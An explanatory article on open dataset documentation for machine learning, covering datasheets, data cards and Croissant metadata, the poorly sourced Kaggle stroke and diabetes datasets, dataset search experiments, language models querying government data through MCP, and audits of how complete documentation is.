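# Open dataset documentation and its effects on reuse, reliability and fairness in machine learning

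## What dataset documentation is and what it is expected to do

Dataset documentation is written material that explains what a dataset contains, where the data came from, how they were collected and labelled, and what they are suitable for. It matters in machine learning because models are programs that learn patterns from examples, and they learn the mistakes in those examples too. Many of the examples come from open datasets, which anyone may download and reuse, usually under a stated licence. People who train models on these datasets have often had no contact with the people who collected them, so the documentation may be their only source of information about how the data were made. Researchers, conferences, repositories and lawmakers ask dataset publishers to provide documentation, expecting it to help people find suitable data, use them properly and train more reliable and fairer models.

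### A dataset with no history

Alexander Gibson, a PhD student at Queensland University of Technology, needed patient data for research on clinical prediction models, which estimate a person's chance of having or developing a disease. He quickly found plenty on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where users post datasets for others to download. But he told Retraction Watch in *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* that when he tried to find out where the data had come from, he found no information at all.

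Files of this kind look complete. *Stroke Data*, an online copy of the description of one Kaggle stroke dataset, lists twelve columns, among them age, hypertension, average blood glucose, body mass index, smoking status and a last column that holds a 1 for anyone who had a stroke. That is enough to train a model on. But the description gives the origin only as "(Confidential Source)", and from the columns alone a user cannot learn:

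- who collected the data, in which country or hospital, and in what years;
- how the collectors chose these patients, and from what larger group;
- how anyone diagnosed the strokes or measured the glucose;
- whether an ethics board approved the collection;
- whether the rows describe real patients.

Close inspection can raise suspicions about a dataset, but it could not reveal the history of two Kaggle datasets that Gibson went on to study, one on stroke and one on diabetes. The datasets contained thousands of duplicate patient records and very few missing values, an odd combination for data from real clinics. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, checked both against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models. They found nothing on when, where, why or how anyone had collected the data, and QUT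 (2026) reported the score as 0 out of 9.

Researchers had nonetheless built prediction models on the two datasets in 125 published studies, and Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models had reached clinical practice. Some of the papers gave their own accounts of where the data came from. For the same stroke dataset, two papers cited clinics in Bangladesh, another cited clinical volunteers, and another cited health records from the consultancy McKinsey. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the articles.

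The case illustrates most of the terms needed to discuss dataset documentation. *Metadata* are information about a dataset, such as its column names, creator and licence. They are *machine-readable* when they follow a fixed format that software can read without interpreting prose. *Provenance* is the record of where data came from and what people did to them, and the two Kaggle datasets had almost no such record. *Discoverability* is how easily a person or program that needs a dataset can find it. The two datasets were very easy to find, which was part of the problem. A *downstream model* is one trained or tested on a dataset, usually by someone who had no part in making the dataset.

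### Where the formats came from

Scientists in many fields worried about badly described data before machine learning researchers took up the problem. A group from universities, industry, funding agencies and publishers set out *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (2016). FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Interoperable data work easily with other people's data and tools. As summarized in *FAIR Data*, the first two principles call for a globally unique and persistent identifier for data and metadata, and for rich metadata to describe the data. The group particularly emphasized that software should be able to find and use the data automatically.

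A dataset could satisfy much of that and still leave a model developer not knowing, for example, who labelled the sentences or what dialect they spoke. Three proposals from 2018 were meant to supply this kind of context. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, which describe, among other things, the labellers' backgrounds. Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed the Dataset Nutrition Label, modelled on the panel on food packets. In March of that year, Timnit Gebru, Jamie Morgenstern and colleagues circulated the first draft of their proposal for datasheets, which became the best known of the three.

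Google then introduced data cards. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes two years of work with 12 teams at a large technology company, which produced 22 cards and a template covering 31 aspects of a dataset. A card should hold information that shaped the data but that readers could not infer from the data, a need that Gibson's search illustrates. When the team asked 30 in-house experts for examples of exemplary documentation, the experts could name none but easily named bad ones. The similar term *dataset card* refers to the description page attached to a dataset in a repository such as Hugging Face.

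### The seven parts of a datasheet

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where even a capacitor comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet has seven groups of questions that roughly follow the life of a dataset.

| Part | A sample question, paraphrased | Why a user would care |
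|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the creators make the dataset, and for what task? | A dataset made for one task may suit another badly |
| Composition | Is this everything, or a sample of some larger set, and does the sample represent that set? | Results from a lopsided sample may not carry over |
| Collection process | Did the people in the data consent? | Legal and ethical exposure passes to the user |
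| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the creators keep the raw data too? | Text reduced to word counts is useless for tasks that depend on word order |
| Uses | Are there tasks that the dataset should not serve? | The creators may know of a hazard that the user would miss |
| Distribution | What licence or terms of use apply? | Some uses may breach them |
| Maintenance | Is there a list of known errors? | Someone may already have found the fault |

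Creators are meant to read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer each group at the matching stage of the work. The questions are worded to discourage a plain yes or no. Gebru and colleagues settled on this wording after revising the questions for about a year, partly by trying them on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in their own section, so the final version spreads them through the other sections.

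A datasheet gives users the facts they need to decide whether a dataset suits their purpose. Creators benefit mainly from answering the questions, because doing so makes them think about their assumptions while they can still change course. For this reason, Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the form. They also wrote that datasheets "are not intended to serve as verification or proof" of what a dataset contains, a limit that some later advocates have overlooked.

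Their own worked example shows why the limit matters. Labeled Faces in the Wild is a 2007 collection of 13,233 news photographs for testing whether software can tell if two pictures show the same person. Its datasheet reports that 77.5% of the subjects are male, 83.5% are white, and only 1.57% are 20 or younger, which would be very useful to anyone building face recognition for a school. But other researchers published these figures in 2014, seven years after the dataset's release.

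Other answers are weaker. The answer on whether an ethics board reviewed the collection is "Unknown". The answer to a question about sensitive data, such as racial origin, is that the dataset holds nothing confidential because everything came from news stories, which does not address whether the data is sensitive. The number of people appears as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another. The higher figure is right, since 1,680 people have several photographs and 4,069 have one. These faults are minor. But ordinary publishers will probably do worse, because here the inventors of the format filled in the form themselves, for a dataset they had picked largely because its creators had documented it so well.

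### The chain of claimed effects

The case for asking publishers to document their data, which some governments have now written into law, runs from a form to a better model. Laid out in full, it has six steps:

1. Somebody writes the documentation.
2. What they write is accurate.
3. A person who needs data finds the dataset.
4. That person reads the documentation and understands it.
5. The person then acts differently: picks another dataset, corrects this one, or narrows what the model is for.
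6. The resulting model is more reliable or fairer.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the whole chain fails if any step fails. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all six succeeding would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The 80% is invented for illustration, but the overall chance of success can be low for other values too, even when each step is likely to succeed.

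Real failures are easy to find at most of the links. The two Kaggle datasets fail at the start because nobody recorded their provenance. Another Kaggle dataset, a folder of photographs titled "droopy", had a description, but it was false. Its creator claimed 1,024 images of "different patients", but Gibson and his supervisor, the statistician Adrian Barnett, found images repeated several times, people with Bell's palsy (a facial paralysis that is not a stroke) and Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. The creator had also marked the folder for educational purposes, but a team publishing in *Scientific Reports* trained a stroke detector on it. Kaggle eventually removed the folder for violating intellectual property rights, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026).

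How easily people can find a dataset is separate from its quality and depends heavily on metadata that search engines can read, in formats such as Croissant. Kaggle hosts more than 550,000 datasets, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, and Kaggle users had no trouble finding the undocumented ones.

Readers can fail to understand documentation even when it is accurate and complete. Pushkarna and colleagues observed that dataset producers tended to assume readers had deep technical knowledge and long experience with similar data, though few had both. Participants in their studies complained that documents meant to create transparency were opaque.

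Some readers understand a dataset's problems and use it anyway. One of the papers built on the Kaggle data acknowledged that the provenance information was missing and still made clinical recommendations. Readers who want to fix a problem may not have the means. For example, someone who learns that a face dataset contains almost no children may have no photographs of children to add.

The chain leaves out one way documentation could work. If a creator reads the questions early and changes the dataset in response, every later user benefits, including those who never open the datasheet. Pushkarna and colleagues report something like this in their case studies, where writing a card led teams to ask why so many values in their data were "unknown". The effect is plausible and would take little extra effort to produce, but the evidence is a company's account of its own tool, with no comparison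 group of teams that wrote no card.

### What the designers of the tools have shown

*From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, February 2026) gives the broadest account of how much proof the inventors of these formats have offered that the formats have the effects expected of them. It is a scoping review, which maps a body of work without grading the quality of each study. In February 2025 the team searched computing databases, two repositories, the proceedings of two major conferences and Google. After following up references and removing duplicates, they had 1,582 items. One author discarded most of these on a first pass, which left 115.

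Three authors then practised on random samples of 20 until they agreed on what to include. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.29 to 0.54 to 1.0 over three rounds. One of them screened the rest. The final set included 59 publications in English, of which 51 proposed tools and eight studied tools in practice. The low first score suggests that the field's boundary is rather unclear, and another team might have chosen a somewhat different set.

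Nearly all the designers wanted transparency and accountability, but they disagreed about how documentation would bring these about. The review sorts their views into three purposes, which depend on different links of the chain. The first is reflection by creators. Datasheets belong here, and tools of this kind rely on open questions that take time and thought. The second is scrutiny by users. The Dataset Nutrition Label, the clearest example, presents missing values, summary statistics and correlations so that a data specialist can quickly assess a dataset and perhaps discard it. The third is repair of data infrastructure. Designers with this aim complain that datasets are scattered, badly maintained and hard to tell apart. A few of them want slower, more deliberate practices throughout the making of a dataset, but most offer quick technical fixes that run after the dataset exists.

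These purposes can conflict. A format that software fills in automatically may help with repair but not with reflection. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues point to one tool that condensed the datasheet and dropped its reflective questions without any discussion of the loss. Of the 51 tools, 25 rely on manual writing, 17 are partly automated and nine are almost wholly automated. Tools with some automation have become more common in recent years.

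The review found that designers who aimed to encourage reflection did not show, in their initial proposals, that their questions made creators more reflective or datasets better. Designers who aimed at scrutiny did not show that users analysed datasets faster or more effectively, and those who aimed at repair did not show that anything was repaired. Other researchers have since tested a few of the more widely adopted tools. A missing evaluation does not prove that a tool fails, but the benefits promised in a proposal cannot be treated as results.

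The designers also seldom consulted the people who would have to do the work. For 30 of the 51 tools, the publication did not mention involving stakeholders such as users or policymakers in the design, though some of those teams may have done so without reporting it. Of the other 21, most only gathered opinions, and just two described both asking stakeholders and building the answers into the tool. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues want researchers to pause designing new documentation tools and find out what keeps organisations from using the existing ones.

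## How metadata makes a dataset findable

People who search for a dataset mostly search descriptions of datasets. According to *Dataset search* (2019), a survey of the field, Google's dataset search engine and open government data portals both search metadata. The data themselves often contain little that a search engine can match to a query. A folder of photographs contains no words, and a spreadsheet may contain only numbers under column names that outsiders wouldn't understand.

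### From a web page to a search result

Suppose that a university lab has taken 4,200 photographs of apple leaves so that others can train software to spot apple scab, a fungal disease. The lab is invented, but the steps that follow are real. It puts the photographs on its website, on a page that explains what they are. A visitor can tell from the layout which line is the title and which is the licence, but a program cannot do this reliably. The lab therefore adds markup, a block of labelled text in the page's code that visitors do not see. A shortened version might look like this:

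```
{
  "@type": "Dataset",
  "name": "Apple leaf scab photographs",
  "description": "4,200 phone photographs of apple leaves from
                  two orchards in Kent, labelled healthy or scab",
  "creator": "Orchard Imaging Lab",
  "license": "CC BY 4.0",
  "dateModified": "2026-03-02"
}
```

The labels come from schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing the contents of web pages, which Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Yandex founded. Google Dataset Search, a search engine that Google launched in 2018, relies on this markup. Benjelloun, Chen and Noy (2020), in *Google Dataset Search by the Numbers*, explained how Google turns marked-up pages into a searchable collection. For the leaf photographs, the process would go roughly as follows:

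1. Google's web crawler, a program that visits pages and copies their contents, reaches the lab's page and picks up the markup.
2. Software converts the markup into simple statements, such as "this dataset has the licence CC BY 4.0". Publishers can write markup in several notations, and this step puts them all into one form.
3. The system removes duplicates. Many repositories put markup on a dataset's own page and also on pages that list search results, so the system keeps the page that describes only one dataset.
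4. It discards records that lack basic properties such as a title or description.
5. It tidies the dates, licences and file formats, and infers the dataset's topic from the title, the description and the rest of the page.
6. The record enters an index, which, like the index of a book, lists where each word occurs.
7. Someone types "apple scab photographs", and the search engine finds the matching records and ranks them.

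A widely used method called BM25 illustrates the principle, though Benjelloun and colleagues do not give Google's ranking formula. BM25 gives a record points for each query word it contains, and more points for rare words. "Scab" appears in few dataset descriptions, so matching it counts for much more than matching "photographs". A search for "fungus" would miss the leaf dataset, because the lab never used that word. Newer methods can avoid this problem by comparing meanings. They turn the query and each description into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings.

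If the lab had left out the markup, there would have been nothing to collect in the first step. The page could still appear in an ordinary web search, but not in Google Dataset Search. *Lessons learned to boost a bioinformatics knowledge base reusability, the Bgee experience* (2023) reports that datasets from GeneCards and UniProtKB, two large and important biological databases, were not directly available in Google Dataset Search because their web pages had no schema.org dataset markup.

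Google's dataset search engine has probably encouraged publishers to add markup. In autumn 2016, when Google had just begun work on it, about 500,000 web pages had schema.org dataset markup, half of them from the US government's portal. By March 2020 the search engine's collection held 28 million datasets from more than 3,700 sites.

### What Croissant adds

The markup above would help someone find the leaf photographs but not use them. A person who downloads them gets a compressed folder of images and a spreadsheet of labels, and has to write code to match each image to its label. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a format that also records how files like these match up. Croissant extends schema.org, so existing search engines can find a Croissant record wherever its publisher puts it online, according to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation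 Format for Responsible AI* (2024).

Croissant has four layers. The dataset metadata layer describes the dataset as a whole, much as the markup above does. The resources layer lists the files. The structure layer describes how the contents of those files form records, such as one photograph with its label. The semantics layer specifies what the values mean for machine learning, such as which field holds the label and which records are for training or testing. An extension adds the responsible-AI fields, for details such as how people collected and labelled the data.

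Here is a simplified record for the leaf dataset.

| Layer | Field | Content | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset metadata | Name | Apple leaf scab photographs | Search |
| Dataset metadata | Description | 4,200 phone photographs from two orchards in Kent, labelled healthy or scab | Search and judging fitness |
| Dataset metadata | Licence | CC BY 4.0 | Judging fitness |
| Resources | File | leaves.zip | Loading |
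| Resources | File set | Every .jpg file in leaves.zip | Loading |
| Resources | File | labels.csv | Loading |
| Structure | Record set | One record per photograph, joined to its row in labels.csv by file name | Loading |
| Semantics | Data types | "Photo" is an image, "condition" is the label | Loading |
| Semantics | Splits | 3,400 photographs for training, 800 for testing | Loading |
| Responsible-AI fields | Data collection | Taken in dry weather in June 2025 | Judging fitness |
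| Responsible-AI fields | Annotator demographics | One botany student | Judging fitness |
| Responsible-AI fields | Use cases | Teaching and prototypes, not spraying decisions | Judging fitness |

A developer who wants to build an app for apple growers might find this dataset through its name and description. The loading fields would let her bring the photographs into common machine learning tools with a few lines of code. The remaining fields should make her cautious, because a model trained on dry leaves from one month and two orchards may do badly on wet leaves in September. If the student mistook other damage for scab, the model will also learn that mistake.

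By 2024, the repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML together described more than 400,000 datasets in the Croissant metadata format, filling in many of the fields automatically. Google Dataset Search also added a filter that limits results to datasets with Croissant records.

The fields that help a user judge whether a dataset suits their purpose probably do little to help them find it. *A Survey on Open Dataset Search in the LLM Era* (2025) describes Google Dataset Search as matching keywords against fields such as titles, descriptions and publishers. If it searches only those three fields, a search for "leaf photographs labelled by experts" would not exclude the student's work.

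Easy loading can also lead users to miss the context a publisher provides. Google chose not to show download links in its dataset results so that people would visit the publisher's page and see the full context before downloading anything. Croissant lets a program fetch and load the data without anyone opening that page. The responsible-AI fields come with the record, but a user has to choose to look at them.

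### How much descriptions matter

Two experiments have measured how search results change when the indexed text changes. In *Keywords are not always the key*, Gan, Das and colleagues (2025) had a language model write three search requests for each of 255 datasets from the London Datastore, the city's open data portal. One request asked for the dataset fairly directly, one described its features, and one only hinted at the need. They then ran all 765 requests against indexes that each contained a single kind of metadata, without titles, and counted how often the right dataset came first. They also calculated the mean reciprocal rank, in which a search scores 1 if the right dataset comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

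| Text in the index | Right dataset ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Topic labels | 5.7% | 0.098 |
| Publisher's keywords | 29.3% | 0.371 |
| Publisher's description | 73.1% | 0.820 |
| Description written by a language model | 88.7% | 0.925 |

Topic labels were likely to do badly on this test because many datasets share a label such as "Transport", so it cannot single one out. Such a label could still help someone who is browsing. Keywords did badly partly because only 60.9% of the datasets in the full London catalogue had any.

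The advantage of the model-written descriptions is harder to interpret. A language model wrote the search requests from the datasets' titles, and the prompt for the descriptions also included them, so requests and descriptions may have shared wording that real users would not choose. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that real searches are messier, that a small collection may inflate the scores, and that some of the publishers' descriptions were poor. Careful human descriptions might have scored much closer to the model's.

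The system in *AutoDDG* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first calculates facts about a table, such as the range of values in each column, so that the language model does not have to infer them from a few rows. The model then writes one description for readers and a longer one for search engines that adds related terms and possible uses. The team tested keyword search with BM25 and scored the results with NDCG@20, which compares the top 20 results with the best possible ordering and gives most weight to the highest places, with 1 as a perfect score.

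On a benchmark of 120 queries about US federal data, the publishers' descriptions scored 0.694 and the best search-focused descriptions scored 0.877. On a second benchmark, with 32 queries based on questions from online forums, the score rose only from 0.688 to 0.725, and descriptions written for readers scored 0.670, slightly worse than the publishers' descriptions. An index of raw column names and sample values did worse than the publishers' descriptions on both benchmarks, so searching the tables' contents alone would not have made the datasets easier to find.

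The benchmarks' designs partly explain the difference between them. In the second, about 10 of the 19 candidate datasets for a typical query were relevant, which left little room for better descriptions to help. In the first, only about 12 of 169 were relevant. But the first benchmark's relevance labels are also open to question. The team checked a sample of 233 matches from the original labels and found only 23 to be correct. They replaced those matches with the top results from search engines such as Google Dataset Search and treated these as correct. The large gain may therefore partly reflect agreement with existing search engines.

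Both experiments used tables, and neither involved people looking for data. They are good evidence that a full description in ordinary prose helps search, but how much it helps real users remains uncertain.

### When more context made descriptions worse

*Less Is More?* (Gan, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models write better dataset descriptions when given more information about the dataset. Four small language models described 252 datasets from the London Datastore. Each model wrote one description from the title alone, another from the title and column names, and a third from the title, column names and a few sample rows. A fifth model scored the descriptions from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including clarity, coverage and information about provenance.

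| Model | Change after adding column names | Further change after adding sample rows | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | −0.073 | +0.031 | −0.042 |
| Qwen | −0.221 | +0.022 | −0.199 |
| Mistral | −0.158 | +0.060 | −0.098 |
| Gemma | −0.136 | +0.115 | −0.021 |

Adding column names lowered the average score for every model, and adding sample rows recovered only part of the loss. With column names, the models tended to list columns and repeat unexplained abbreviations, and they wrote less about what the dataset was for. The changes were small on a five-point scale, and larger models might behave differently.

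The title-only descriptions may also have scored highly because a model that knows only the title can invent a plausible purpose, update schedule or set of limitations, and the scoring did not establish whether such details were true. Given only the title "Financial Capability and Child Poverty", one model wrote a fluent account with speculative definitions of the variables and imagined data sources. With column names and sample rows, the description was drier but had more basis in the data. The experiment shows that extra context can lower the score a language model gives a description, but not that it makes the description less accurate, and it quite likely makes it more accurate.

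The same caution applies to a comparison with the publishers' own descriptions. With full context, the scoring model chose the generated text for 73% to 93% of the datasets, depending on which model had written it. But Gan and colleagues point out that language models may score long, complete-sounding prose above a short, accurate catalogue entry.

### AI systems that query government data

Many people now ask a chatbot their questions and never visit a data portal, so the chatbot has to find the right dataset and extract the right number from it. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues tested this in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, a US government report released in May 2026, using questions with exact numerical answers. Without help, ChatGPT and Gemini answered 2.1% of questions correctly for CDC PLACES, a health dataset, and none for USAspending, which covers federal spending. When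 the team supplied simulated responses from the databases, the models gave the correct value nearly every time, which shows that their difficulty was in getting the data.

The team then connected a model to the databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server gives the model a list of tools, each with a written description. If a user asks what share of adults in a county went to the dentist in 2018, the model reads the descriptions, picks the tool for health data and fills in the year, the measure and the type of area. The server turns these into a database query and returns the result. Accuracy rose from 18% to 95% with this connection. The team ran the MCP tests with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so newer models may need less help.

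The descriptions of the tools are a form of dataset documentation, and they proved hard to write well. The Open Knowledge Foundation, the nonprofit that created the widely used portal software CKAN, ran two pilots in 2026 with the governments of Brazil and Uruguay. The Brazilian pilot used data on parliamentary amendments, and the Uruguayan one used the country's National Energy Balance. The foundation's *MCP for open data portals* (2026) explains that connecting a model to the data was relatively straightforward, but understanding the data took longer than writing the code. For instance, someone had to explain whether "import" included energy that only passed through Uruguay, and whether the figures were provisional or final, because neither a developer nor a language model could safely work this out from a column name.

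In one test, the system attributed changes in Uruguay's energy data partly to "climate factors", although the dataset contained no climate data. A citation would not have solved this, because it shows where a number came from but not whether the data support the explanation next to it. The teams improved the descriptions by testing questions the public often asked, having people who knew the data check the answers, and rewriting the parts that had misled the model.

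Mendoza and colleagues warn of a similar problem with chatbots that have no direct connection to the data. A user may see a link to the official PLACES website, conclude that the answer is authoritative, and rely on a figure that the chatbot retrieved wrongly or that never came from PLACES.

The Latin American pilots produced useful lessons but no published accuracy figures comparable to the American ones. The Open Knowledge Foundation nevertheless promises in the welcome text of its public prototype, *Open Data Chat*, that "Every reply is accurate, transparent and verifiable". The "climate factors" answer is a good reason to doubt that this is true of every reply. *Traceable AI Answers for Public Data* (Thaimai, 2026) reports that audience members at the project's closing event in September suggested adding sample questions or typical uses to catalogue metadata. This would fit what the pilots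 learned, since real questions exposed the vague descriptions. A Uruguayan official was also concerned about the cost of running the language models.

### Where the link breaks

The simplest problem is a missing description. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,121 of 23,520 datasets in the index of Auctus, another dataset search engine, had no description, and another 2,346 had descriptions of ten words or fewer. Google Dataset Search would exclude the datasets with no description even if their pages had markup. Pages can also disappear or lose their metadata after Google has indexed them. Of 14 million dataset addresses in Google's collection in June 2019, 37% were gone or no longer had dataset metadata nine months later.

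Wrong metadata are harder to catch because a search engine mostly has to rely on what publishers provide. Some sites put dataset markup on pages that contain no dataset to attract visitors, and Benjelloun and colleagues admit that their filters miss some of these pages. Honest publishers also make mistakes. New York City's "2022 Yellow Taxi Trip Data" contains trips from several years, so a researcher who trusts the title could get the wrong totals for 2022.

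Other errors come from fields that people interpret differently. Schema.org has separate fields for a dataset's creator and its publisher, but Google found that data owners do not really distinguish between them. Akhtar and colleagues saw the same confusion when nine volunteers wrote metadata for ten well-known datasets, with three people describing each one. Their answers averaged 0.74 for the licence but only 0.26 for the publisher on a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. The measure is crude, since two people can give the same answer in different words. But the volunteers all came from the community that developed Croissant, so ordinary publishers are unlikely to be more consistent.

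Publishers also don't consistently distinguish between the dates on which they created, published and modified a dataset, so Google uses the most recent one. Old data can therefore look new if somebody has recently edited the record.

Ranking may also favour datasets that are already popular. If a search engine or repository uses clicks or downloads as a sign of quality, the datasets at the top attract more of both and tend to stay there, while a new dataset starts with none, even if it is better. It is unclear how much this happens in Google Dataset Search. Over two weeks in May 2020, about 2.1 million of its 28 million datasets appeared in the top 100 results for users' searches. Popularity could explain some of this concentration, but so could the narrow range of subjects people searched for early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

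### Better search for unsuitable data

A search engine that matches words or meanings can find datasets on the right subject but can't assess the quality of their data. Better descriptions can therefore bring more visitors to poor datasets as well as good ones, and the extra visitors benefit only if they can tell which datasets to reject.

A language model could write a fluent description of the Kaggle stroke dataset from its column names, and a version written for search might add that the data suit research on clinical prediction. The dataset would then probably rank higher in searches by clinical prediction researchers, who should avoid it, and its origin would still be obscure.

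Restricting a search to datasets with Croissant records would not reliably exclude such cases. Kaggle, among other repositories, publishes these records, and a record can contain everything a program needs to load a dataset but no information about where the data came from.

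## How much documentation exists and how accurate it is

The two Kaggle datasets in Gibson's study had none of the provenance information on the checklist, but those two could be unusually bad. Several teams have examined larger samples to measure how much publishers usually disclose. There is less evidence on whether the disclosures are accurate, which is harder to check.

### How researchers score completeness

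Researchers usually measure how complete a dataset's documentation is by listing the fields a good description should have and calculating the share that are filled in. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, scored a field 1 if they could find the information and 0 if they could not. They left out fields that did not apply, such as consent for a dataset with no people in it.

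Percentages from different studies are not directly comparable, because small choices in the method can change the score. Suppose that a description has ten expected fields, of which four are filled, four are empty and two do not apply. Rondina and colleagues' method leaves out the two that do not apply, so it would give 4 out of 8, or 50%. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), which presents a system for writing dataset and model cards automatically, counts fields that do not apply as complete and weights each answer by confidence, from 0.25 for low to 1 for certain. Its index would give the same description 60% if all four answers were certain, and 40% if confidence in them were medium.

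None of this shows whether the answers are true. *TEDI* (2025), a set of indicators for comparing dataset documentation, consists largely of questions that begin "Does the document mention". If the publisher of the apple leaf dataset wrote that three plant pathologists had labelled the photographs, when one botany student had done it, the false answer would score the same as a true one. A publisher who admitted to no longer knowing who labelled them could score lower. Weighting answers by confidence does not solve this, because a person or a program can be certain and wrong.

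Rondina and colleagues treat completeness as something to check before correctness, which is reasonable because nobody can check an answer that does not exist. However, a low completeness score is more informative than a high one, because it shows that something is missing, whereas a description with a full score could still be entirely false.

### What 100 popular datasets left out

Rondina and colleagues checked 25 popular datasets from each of four repositories against their list of expected information: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. They read only each dataset's download page and excluded academic papers, because papers serve a different purpose and may contain different information. Very few datasets had more than half of the expected information.

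| Information on the download page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks the dataset has already served | 95% |
| Description of the records | 92% |
| Licence or terms of use | 79% |
| How the creators obtained the data | 53% |
| Sampling, cleaning and labelling | 39% |
| Period of collection | 19% |
| Who collected the data, and their pay | 8% |
| Consent (only datasets about people) | 5% |
| Uses the creators advise against | 2% |
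| List of known errors | 0% |

Publishers mostly explained what people could do with a dataset and wrote much less about how it was made. Only two of the 100 pages, both on Hugging Face, advised against any particular use.

The results depended heavily on the repository. Every OpenML page had information about missing values, but no Hugging Face page did. Every OpenML and UC Irvine page had a licence or terms of use, compared with 48% of Hugging Face pages. When a repository has a field for a piece of information, or calculates it automatically, nearly every dataset tends to have it. Part of a completeness score therefore measures the website's design rather than the publisher's care. This also suggests that repositories could fill some of the gaps fairly easily by adding fields.

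The audit has two weaknesses. Popular datasets are often old, and nobody had updated any of the OpenML or UC Irvine datasets, or their documentation, since the start of 2021. The findings are also older than their 2025 date. The published version appeared in the proceedings of a 2023 conference, and Hugging Face grew nearly tenfold after the team collected its data.

More recent figures suggest that the problem persists. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 3,338 datasets, along with models and apps further down the chain, and found that 34.7% of the datasets had no README, the file that holds the dataset card on Hugging Face. It also found that 96.5% had no separate licence file, although a publisher can name a licence in the card instead. In the same audit, only 7.1% of 1.9 million Hugging Face models listed their training datasets in their metadata, which makes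 it hard to trace which models were trained on a badly documented dataset.

### Datasets from a leading conference

*Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) assessed 25 datasets from the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has run since 2021. Its rubric is based on the standards of archivists and data curators and covers 19 dimensions, such as ethics, data collection and representativeness. On each dimension, a dataset passes or fails a minimum standard and then receives "none", "partial" or "full" for a standard of excellence.

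Six of the 25 datasets had no datasheet or similar document. Some creators of the other 19 lost essential details by altering the standard template. Other answers were ambiguous, or the team could not verify them independently.

The rubric goes deeper than a count of filled fields, but it depends more on judgement. When three raters read the same discussion of one dataset's possible negative impacts, one rated it "full", one "partial" and one "none". Raters also interpreted terms differently. Archivists call data reliable if they truly represent the facts they are supposed to record, but one rater took the word to mean that the dataset would be maintained and easy to find. Disagreements fell from 32% of ratings in the training round to 7% in the last round, after the team repeatedly revised the rubric and its instructions. The last round covered only five datasets, so a new group of raters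 might not agree as well.

*On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) covers more papers and reports better results for the conference. It compares 232 dataset papers from the NeurIPS track with papers from data journals, which publish descriptions of scientific datasets.

| Information in the paper | Data journals | NeurIPS track |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on generalising from the data | 8.14% | 65.08% |
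| Social concerns | 12.35% | 58.36% |
| Context of the speech (language datasets) | 17.21% | 72.22% |

The NeurIPS papers did far better, though more than a third still had nothing on the limits of generalising. It isn't clear how much of the difference arises because the conference encourages authors to document datasets. Authors who write for machine learning researchers may be more likely to discuss such limits anyway, since their readers will train models on the data.

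*A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* reports that even at NeurIPS, the origin of datasets was often unclear because authors described their filtering and curation ambiguously. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) criticises the conference's policies because, despite real progress, they still mainly emphasise descriptive metadata. An author can follow such a policy without showing that the labels are good.

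### What 602 dataset papers contain

Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *CroissantMiner*. They collected 602 papers that introduce datasets, mostly datasets with many downloads on Hugging Face, and looked for the information needed to fill 30 fields of a Croissant record. Ten were core fields, such as name and licence, and 20 were responsible-AI fields. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, drafted all 30 entries for each paper. Human annotators then checked the drafts for 102 papers, but not for the other 500.

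On average, the papers documented 19.2 of the 30 fields, or 64%. Papers on question-answering datasets documented the most, with an average of 21.0 fields, and papers on robotics datasets documented the fewest, with 17.7. Papers documented some fields far more often than others.

| Field | 102 papers checked by people | 500 papers read only by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 100% | 100% |
| Creator | 100% | 100% |
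| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
| Collection method | 100% | 99% |
| Known limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Social impact | 66% | 42% |
| Annotator demographics | 43% | 30% |
| Sensitive personal information | 30% | 26% |
| Collection period | 26% | 21% |
| Licence | 24% | 19% |
| Handling of missing data | 13% | 5% |

Across 602 papers, more than 99% gave core information such as the dataset's name and creator, while fewer than 25% gave the collection period or explained missing data. A developer who does not know when a dataset was collected cannot tell whether prices, slang or medical practice have changed since then. If blank values in a hospital dataset mean that doctors saw no reason to order a test, a model that treats them as random gaps could learn something false.

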